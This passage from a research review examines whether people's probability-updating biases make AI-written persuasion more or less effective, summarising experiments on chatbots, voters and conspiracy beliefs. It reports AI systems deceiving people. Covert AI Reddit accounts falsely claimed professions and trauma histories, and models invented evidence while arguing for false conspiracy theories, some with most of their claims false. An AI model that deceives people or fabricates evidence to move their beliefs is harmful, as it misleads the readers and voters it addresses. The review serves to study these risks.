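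Readers who notice the flood also become less confident in true items. In the example, their confidence in a label falls from 91% to 50%, whether the label is honest or false, while readers who do not notice would remain 91% confident in both. A public that correctly learned to distrust anonymous, well-written text would be harder to deceive, but honest writers without an established name would also find it harder to inform that public.

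### Changing how people read known facts

So far the sender has supplied evidence, real or fake. A sender can also supply only an explanation of known facts, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call model persuasion.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she thinks one rate applies to all five companies, she gives the next company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That raises the estimate to 80%. His account also fits the record better, because two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 8.3% under his account and 1.7% under hers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that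 people adopt whichever available account best fits the facts, so she accepts his, even if hers is true.

A Bayesian would also consider how plausible each account was beforehand. Suppose she had been 90% sure that nothing had changed and had split the remaining 10% equally among the four points at which a change could have happened. The record would then take her to only 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's investor has no prior view of how plausible the accounts are, because she relies on persuaders to think of them. Her mistake resembles complete base-rate neglect, applied to explanations instead of claims. She also does not adjust for the entrepreneur having chosen his explanation after seeing the record.

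Persuaders who offer explanations for known facts face a limit. An explanation that fits the facts very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their beliefs. A persuader could not convince basketball fans that one successful free throw marks a future star, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Competition strengthens this limit because rival persuaders have to offer ever better-fitting explanations, which tend to leave people's beliefs close to where they started. But a persuader does better if he can privately give different explanations to people with different starting beliefs. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can do this for each user.

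In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory with pairs of online participants, each made up of an adviser and an investor. Both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures and knew that its chief executive had changed once during that time. The investor had to estimate the company's current chance of success. The adviser sent him an account of when the change had happened and what the chance of success was before and after it. A third of advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. The investor knew this, but not which kind of adviser he had.

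Advisers with an incentive to mislead investors did mislead them, even when both sides knew that the adviser had no extra information. A strategically sophisticated investor would learn nothing from such an adviser. The advisers also adjusted the parts of their accounts that did not affect anyone's pay. An adviser who wanted a high estimate might date the change of chief executive earlier, so that more of the good years fell under the new one, and then lower the old one's chance of success to match. Investors moved further towards accounts that fitted the record better.

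In another version, investors chose between a human adviser's account and one from a computer. In the first round the computer's account was exactly true, yet investors chose the human's 49% of the time. This suggests that investors could not recognise the true account when they saw it next to a rival, though it does not mean that advisers deceived half of them, since some advisers were paid to be accurate. With only ten years of partly random results, the true account often fits the record worse than one tailored to it.

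Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, including telling them the adviser's incentives and asking them for their own estimate before they saw his account. None brought the average investor closer to the truth.

Underinference offers little protection here, as with framing, because the persuader adds no new evidence to which β would apply. Fact-checking also helps little if every fact is correct. Neither paper tested AI-written explanations. But language models are well suited to finding an account that fits a given set of facts and leads to a chosen conclusion, and they can do this separately for each reader.

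### What covert AI agents wrote

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The users did not know they were talking to machines and had not consented to take part. The researchers also used AI to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the platform banned the accounts.

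The forum's moderators later released the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) audited 1,532 of them for reasoning errors that readers might pick up. They found that 44% used vivid or memorable cases as evidence of how common something was, and 41% judged how likely something was by how well it fitted a stereotype or a coherent story. Only 22 comments (1.4%) showed base-rate neglect.

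That last figure depends on a strict definition, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Jaidka and Ahmed counted base-rate neglect only when the relevant base rate was available in the context, which it seldom is in an online argument. The two common errors are closely related to base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky's participants neglected the base rate because they judged Jack by his resemblance to a stereotypical engineer. A comment that offers a striking case and no statistics encourages the same mistake, even if there is no base rate to ignore.

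The audit has some weaknesses. A language model did the coding, although it agreed with each of two human annotators about 95% of the time on a test sample. Jaidka and Ahmed compared the results with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, not with human replies in the same threads. They coded only what the comments contained, so the audit does not show whether any of these techniques changed a reader's mind.

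About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, and 43% claimed an identity such as a profession or a history of trauma. On a forum of real people, "I work in this field" is weak evidence that the writer does, because people who work in a field are more likely to say so. An AI system has no job and no past, so all of these claims were false. A user who gave them the weight they would deserve from a person misjudged the evidence, even if she updated on it correctly.

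## How far AI-written persuasion moves people in experiments

Researchers use controlled experiments to find out whether people believe what an AI system writes, which an audit of its comments cannot show. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to read a persuasive message or talk to a persuasive chatbot, or to do something unrelated. Afterwards they ask everyone again and compare the two groups' average answers. The participants are ordinary people, so the results already include the effect of whatever updating biases they have.

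An average effect of ten points, like an average β, can combine very different changes in different people. We also can't infer from it how many votes changed, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 has switched sides.

Some researchers instead divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This allows comparisons between different scales, but the result depends on who took part. In one experiment described below, belief rose by 13.6 points, or 1.19 standard deviations. The second figure is so large because the researchers admitted only people who started between 25 and 75, which kept the standard deviation to about 11 points. In a more varied sample with a standard deviation of 30, the same shift would be 0.45 standard deviations.

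### AI systems against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, including the contest in which AI systems beat elite debaters, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

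The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions, and they had good reason to try hard. They chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second attempt after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
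|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans from the different groups.

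The AI systems were more persuasive than the coached debaters until Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI replies to about the debaters' speed and length. Normally the AI systems answered in less than a second with 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the AI systems did exactly as well as the debaters. Participants also rated the AI arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

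Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of this. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. But the explanation is probably incomplete. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI systems, even though they made only four or five claims per conversation, judging by how much coaching had increased the number.

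In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years got participants to give 6.6 pence more than the control group, and an AI system got them to give 21.3 pence more.

That is real behaviour, but it involves very little money, and changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI systems raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points. But across versions of the chatbot, the effect on attitudes was uncorrelated with the effect on behaviour.

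Most of the change in attitudes also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. We would expect this fading if people neglect their earlier beliefs as new messages arrive, but ordinary forgetting would produce the same pattern.

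### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already linked persuasion to the quantity of information. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted opinion less than those given the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

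Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the models that made the most claims tended to be the least accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive features they had tested. It would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. It would therefore make nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

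The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 experiments provide better evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied. People apparently gave false claims about as much weight as true ones, which is the error of misjudging evidence that the previous section described.

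### Voters in three countries

Voters in a national election have already heard a lot about the candidates, so they might be harder to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates and then said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

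The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking to a chatbot that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the opponent.

| Election | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| United States | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures combine the support a candidate gains from one chatbot with the support lost to the other. Compared with participants' answers before the conversation, the US chatbots raised support for Harris by 2.1 points and for Trump by 1.4. That is still a lot for one short conversation. Lin and colleagues report that the effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

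Facts seem to have mattered here too, though less consistently. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after conversations with a chatbot that argued for him, but by only 2.5 points when researchers had told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. The restriction made no clear difference to the stated vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. This is consistent with roughly Bayesian updating, because someone who knows little about a question should learn more from one conversation. Party loyalty could also explain it, since the ballot measure divided the parties less than the presidential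 race did.

The experiments measured stated intentions rather than votes, and did so under unusual conditions. Participants knew the AI system would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to talk to it, which many voters would not do.

### Arguing for something false

These experiments can't show whether it is harder to persuade people of a falsehood than of a truth, because opinions about policies and candidates are not simply true or false. Costello and colleagues tested that in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, because committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many other ways. An AI system then argued for the theory with half of them and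 against it with the other half.

There was no control group, but people who discussed an unrelated topic in earlier experiments of this kind hardly changed their beliefs. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, yet participants in the first experiment gave them an average rating of 55 before the conversation.

The first experiment used GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models from several companies, with their normal safeguards. The AI systems were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

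| AI system | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

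When the models were free to lie, arguing for the truth did not consistently shift average belief more than arguing for falsehood, but it did produce large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Making more false claims did not clearly make models more persuasive either. Of the three newer models in the table, Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least, although it also declined to argue for the theory more often than the other two.

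Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one about the same. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations it often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. But based on their figures, weaker arguments appear to have mattered at least as much. Where the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, only 64% of the standard model's effect, and this reduction accounts for more than half of the drop.

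Those 7.6 points are a reason to doubt that fact-checking will be enough. The model still raised belief in theories that were almost all false, and it did so mostly with accurate statements. It could pick out suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explained them.

A fourth newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued for the theories in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. In most of the rest it argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points on average. So a capable model can resist such instructions, but the other three newer models followed them at least 88% of the time, and someone spreading disinformation can choose which model to use.

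Corrections worked well. After an AI system had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second AI system then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. This lower endpoint need not be an overreaction, since the second conversation also gave people new evidence against the theory. However, the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, answered the exact claims each person had heard, and reached everyone who had heard them, which seldom happens with a fabricated news story.

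In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by about 9 points, increases that were not quite statistically significant, and Gemini raised it by 4.

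People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong could damage their reputation. If so, people who believe a false story will spread it less than its effect on their beliefs would suggest. However, the posts were only an exercise, and nobody published them.

### Articles and posts

Most of these results come from conversations, but a fake news story cannot answer a reader's objections. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a chatbot. A message written by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a newer model, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. With both models, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation that lasted several minutes.

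In the United States, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no detectable benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages. The British study is probably better evidence on whether conversation increases persuasion, because it was large enough to detect a difference of a few points.

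In writing, AI systems have so far been about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI systems' favour, and the data were compatible with anything from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale where answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.02 would be 0.6 points. A difference this small means that AI-written and human-written text had about the same effect, not that the AI-written text had none.

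The result is compatible with the AI systems' later victory over the debaters, because seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message and the search for studies ended in May 2025, before most of the models in that contest existed. Results also varied widely between studies. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, topic and format together, conversation had a large advantage over single messages. But in the same analysis GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than its successor GPT-4, so twelve comparisons were probably too few for the analysis to be reliable.

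One of the seven studies, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared short human-written texts with ones by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, in a sample of 4,116 people. The earliest of the seven studies suggested that AI-written text was slightly less persuasive than human writing, but later ones raised the average to about equal. An older and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments and also found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes about equally.

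For fabricated articles and posts, an effect of six or seven points is a better initial estimate than thirteen. Even that estimate comes from people paid to read a message about policy, whereas someone scrolling past a false story may not read it at all.

### Arguing back less

People may also respond differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to a person, but an AI system wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial answer. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people thought that an AI system's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

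People who argue back have to think of reasons for their own view, and those reasons are also evidence. Without them, people update on only one side of the case and can be too easily persuaded, even if they weigh everything they hear correctly. If people argue back less with a machine, telling them that they are talking to one may not protect them and might even make them easier to persuade. However, the questions Tomaino described were trivial, and people may argue harder about politics whether they think they are talking to a person or a machine.

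### What the averages say about updating biases

In these experiments, AI-written text changed participants' opinions despite whatever biases they had, and in conversation it changed them more than expert humans did. This rules out the claim that biases protect people completely. But the average effects don't show whether the biases made persuasion weaker or stronger, because nobody knows how far people without those biases would have moved.

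Costello and colleagues' experiments come closest to allowing a calculation, because participants rated how likely a claim was to be true. In the first experiment, average belief rose from 55 to about 69. If we treat these averages as one reader's beliefs, her odds increased by a factor of 1.8. The same answers could come from a reader who thought the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and weighed it correctly, one who thought the ratio was 3.2 and underinferred (β = 0.5), or one who thought it was about 1.5 and overinferred (β = 1.5).

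The link between persuasion and the number of claims is just as ambiguous. More claims should persuade a Bayesian more if they are accurate and independent. But a chatbot that makes 37 claims has chosen them all to support one side, and a reader who ignores this makes a mistake similar to correlation neglect. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between several explanations, including that people simply take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

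Base-rate neglect is even harder to detect, because Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were unsure. Neglecting a prior near 50% changes little, as in the classic urn task. Suppose one reader is a Bayesian who thinks the chatbot's case has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and another has α = 0.5 and thinks the ratio is 2. Both would go from 55% to 69%, so the experiment could not distinguish them. If both had started at 5%, which might be a sensible prior for most conspiracy theories, the Bayesian would have ended at 9% and the other at 31%.

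## How to test whether an updating bias changes the effect of AI-written text

To find out whether an updating bias makes AI-written text more or less persuasive, researchers would have to measure the bias and the persuasion effect in the same people. Economists have measured how people weigh advice from AI systems, and psychologists have looked for traits that make people easier for an AI system to persuade. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that estimates people's α and β and then checks whether these predict how much an AI-written article changes their views.

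### The experiment

Researchers would first give participants neutral problems, such as urn problems, to estimate each person's α and β. Some of these problems should present the evidence piece by piece, so that the prior is the participant's own earlier answer, because people may neglect their own earlier answers less than they neglect statistics. About a week later, the same participants would estimate the probability that each of several factual claims is true. The researchers would then randomly assign them to read an AI-written article, a human-written article of similar length or something unrelated, and ask for the probabilities again. The claims should be harmless and already known to be true or false, and the researchers should tell everyone which are true at the end.

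The researchers would also need to ask participants how strong the article seemed as evidence. If they ask afterward, people who have just changed their minds may exaggerate the evidence to justify themselves, but asking beforehand could make them read more carefully. A separate group could rate the article instead, but that would show only the average reader's impression.

The table shows what Grether's model predicts for an article that seems three times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false.

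| Reader | Change if she thought the claim 10% likely | Change if she thought it 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | +15 points | +6 points |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | +40 points | 0 |
| Underinference (β = 0.5) | +6 points | +4 points |
| Both (α = β = 0.5) | +27 points | −6 points |

As in the courtroom examples, underinference weakens the message in both columns, while base-rate neglect strengthens it only for the improbable claim. The reversal under base-rate neglect is the most valuable prediction, because few other traits would produce it. People who are gullible or eager to please the researchers should change their beliefs more on both kinds of claim. Researchers who test only improbable claims could therefore easily mistake gullibility for base-rate neglect.

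Detecting such differences usually takes many more people than detecting the average effect. Suppose an article raises belief by 6 points on average, and the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. With about 350 people, half of them in a control group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To test whether the effect depends on β, they would have to estimate it separately for people with low and high β, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses only half the sample, and the subtraction combines their errors, so the difference is twice as uncertain as the average effect.

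Precision grows with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a difference between the halves as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half that large takes sixteen times as many, or about 5,600. If a short test of the bias puts a fifth of people in the wrong half, the observed difference shrinks by 40% and the study needs about 15,500 people instead.

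Severe biases would be easier to detect than mild ones. If half the audience had an α of 0.5 and the other half were Bayesian, the 25-point gap in the table would show up in a sample of about 80. At α = 0.88, the gap is only about 5 points, and the study would need about 2,000 people. A study of ordinary size could therefore rule out severe base-rate neglect but not mild neglect. Testing whether a bias changes the difference in effect between AI-written and human-written articles would be harder still, because the two have had about the same effect in earlier experiments.

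### How people weigh AI advice

The closest study to this test used one-line recommendations instead of articles. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, the way evidence comes about), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. Participants estimated how likely the person was to be over 21, saw an AI system's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The verdicts were right 76% of the time. A version of Grether's model fitted to all 60,252 pairs of estimates gave a β of 0.51 and an α of 0.78.

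However, the model fit the answers poorly. When people had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI system disagreed, their average belief rose from 2.5% to about 32%. Bayes' rule would give about 7%, assuming the verdict is independent of what people saw in the photograph, and the fitted model gives about 10%. But people who started just on the other side of 50% from the verdict moved by only about 8 points, while a Bayesian would have moved by more than 20. Kovach and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of participants were closer to a different rule, in which people move part of the way to some threshold if the verdict contradicts them and otherwise keep their original belief.

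If the same were true of articles, sceptics would be easier to persuade than Grether's model implies. But it may not be, because participants typically formed their first impression in about four seconds, and a snap judgement about a stranger's age is easier to abandon than a settled doubt about a conspiracy theory.

Trained experts can underweight AI advice even more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimated probability of each condition. Accuracy was measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the AI prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading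 a weight of 0.88. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should move a radiologist from 50% to 90% moves her only to about 64%.

The radiologists also treated the AI prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This affects the estimate of β because it changes how strong the evidence seemed to them. If they had allowed for the overlap, and for what the X-ray showed about other conditions, the same answers would imply a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two explanations statistically, and the data clearly favoured overlap neglect. They could do this because they had thousands of X-ray readings with an agreed diagnosis, but a researcher studying reactions to a political article has no comparable data.

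### Who is easier to persuade

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion through conversation. People answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI system, that argued for an assigned answer whether or not that answer was right.

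Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when their initial answer was right. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI system could talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. For people who started with the wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. Two people who are both 90% sure may therefore respond very differently, probably because the one who is right more often knows something that exposes a bad argument. Researchers who record only their priors could mistake this difference in knowledge for a difference in β.

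Participants in three of the experiments also completed a questionnaire designed to measure how easily people are persuaded. Their scores predicted little within any single experiment. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4 percentage points more persuasion. Most of this association came from the questions on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high on need for cognition were harder to persuade.

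Costello and colleagues looked for similar differences among the people in their conspiracy experiments. For different kinds of people, they estimated the gap in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. The gap averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, and one standard deviation more trust went with a gap 5.4 points wider. Frequent AI users and more educated people were harder to move. The difference for education was only 1.6 points and barely significant, even in a sample of almost 4,000.

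None of these traits is an updating bias. Trust in AI probably affects how strong the evidence seems, while education and need for cognition could be associated with better inference, more knowledge or both. If α and β predict persuasion about as well as these traits do, an experiment with a few hundred people will probably be too small to detect the relationship.

Skill with numbers may be a poor substitute for a direct measure of bias, because it may not protect people from bias on political questions. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a small table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream, but when the same figures were about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, they were more divided than everyone else. Later attempts to repeat this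 result have had mixed success.

### Bias, different priors or distrust

Kahan and colleagues explained this as motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In the classic 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two supposed studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done and said that reading both had strengthened its original view.

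Some of this is compatible with Bayes' rule. Someone with good reason to think the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds the opposite, just as a chemist would suspect an experiment that contradicted a well-established result. The growing disagreement is harder to justify this way, but Lord and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later repeated the experiment, they randomly assigned people to see different evidence and compared their views afterward. They found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed people the other way.

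Even a real change in belief in the wrong direction is not necessarily a bias. In the mayoral example, a Bayesian who trusted the article went from 20% to 43%. Another reader might think the newspaper would have printed the article whether or not the charge was true, and stay at 20%. A third might think the newspaper invents scandals mainly when it has no real ones, so that the article is two-thirds as likely if the charge is true as if it is false, and drop to 14%. All three follow Bayes' rule. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how reliable a source is, almost any change in belief fits Bayes' rule under some view of the source. The exception is a change in belief by someone who was completely certain, because no evidence should move them.

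Jones and colleagues' experiments show how closely distrust can resemble underinference. They randomly assigned people to an AI adviser that, over four conversations, always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one, and they revealed the right answer after each conversation. In a fifth conversation, the adviser argued against a correct answer that the person was confident about. It succeeded 67% of the time after a good record and 21% after a bad one. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike in their updating biases, so the difference must come from what they had learned about the adviser. A researcher who ignored the adviser's record would conclude that the group with the bad adviser had a much lower β. When participants were not told the right answers, the success rates were 38% after a good record and 48% after a bad one, too close to distinguish.

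Researchers can separate motivated reasoning from these other explanations by designing an experiment in which they know what a Bayesian would conclude. The economist Michael Thaler asked people to guess a politically charged statistic, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true number was higher, or lower, than their guess, and had to judge whether the message was more likely to have come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because participants thought both directions equally likely, a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from the direction of the message. But people trusted the message more when it favoured their own party. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, because neither different priors nor distrust of a particular outlet can explain it.

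Motivated reasoning rarely seems strong enough to reverse the effect of evidence, though. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none made people believe the false claim more strongly. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) reports many survey experiments in which people on opposite sides of an issue moved in the same direction, usually by similar amounts. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments with AI, Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between people's politics and how far the AI system moved them.

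Parallel movement does not show that people update correctly, because people with different priors should move by different amounts. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for example, should take one Bayesian from 10% to 14% and another from 50% to 60%. But parallel movement does mean that a campaign can't count on partisanship to make its opponents' corrections backfire, and that people who dislike a generated story's conclusion may still move somewhat towards it.

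In the direct test, researchers would therefore have to measure how credible readers find the source, or vary its credibility by showing the same article under a trusted name and an unfamiliar one. If readers respond normally to the article under the trusted name but hardly at all under the unfamiliar one, the weak response comes from distrust of the source.

### Why the strongest believers might seem to move most

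Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI system fact-check the claims of Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. In two experiments with 1,802 people, its conversations with them reduced confidence in those claims more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and confidence fell most among people with the strongest initial beliefs.

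Base-rate neglect would produce this pattern. Suppose a fact-check is three times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. A Bayesian who starts at 95% drops to 86%, while one who starts at 60% drops further, to 33%. With base-rate neglect at α = 0.5, the stronger believer falls 36 points and the weaker one 31. So the result could be evidence that people give strong beliefs too little weight when they update, and here that bias would move them closer to the truth.

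Regression to the mean would also produce the pattern, even if nobody had a bias. People's answers contain some noise, such as a careless click or a passing mood. Those who give the highest answers are more likely to have erred upwards, so their next answers will be lower on average. Suppose the average answer is 70 on a 100-point scale, and noise accounts for a fifth of the variation between people. Without any persuasion, people who first answer 95 will average 90 the second time, and people who first answer 55 will average 58. If the AI system then lowers everyone's belief by 10 points, the strong believers will appear to fall by 15 and the weak believers by only 7.

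Researchers can use the control conversation to tell the explanations apart. Strong believers in the control group should show the same drift towards the average, so researchers can subtract it from the change among equally strong believers who talked to the fact-checker. In the invented example, the effect would then be 10 points for both stronger and weaker believers. Only a difference that remained after this subtraction would be evidence that strong believers are easier to move.

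Noise distorts estimates of α in the same way. If a fifth of the variation in people's measured prior log odds is noise, a regression can estimate α at about 0.8 even for perfect Bayesians. To help estimate each radiologist's prior, Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray. That won't work for political beliefs, because one voter's opinion is not a second measurement of another's. Researchers could instead ask each person for her prior twice, some days apart. Simple regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the large moves in the face experiment, because when the AI system confirmed an extreme answer, people changed it by less than one point on average.

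Changes in belief are also hard to measure near the ends of the scale. Someone who gives a rumour a 3% chance cannot show a five-point drop after a correction, and someone at 98% has almost no room to rise. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including only people who were unsure. But a test of α needs improbable claims, so it would be better to let people give answers such as "1 in 1,000".

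Many people also avoid extreme answers, which can look like underinference. Suppose a Bayesian correctly moves from 50% to 90%, but always reports probabilities a quarter of the way back towards 50%, so she says 80%. A researcher would calculate a β of 0.63, although the Bayesian made no error of inference. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by replacing the radiologists' stated probabilities with how often the condition was present when they gave such answers, and their main results held. The same correction would work for articles only if the researchers knew which claims were true.

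### Using language models as participants

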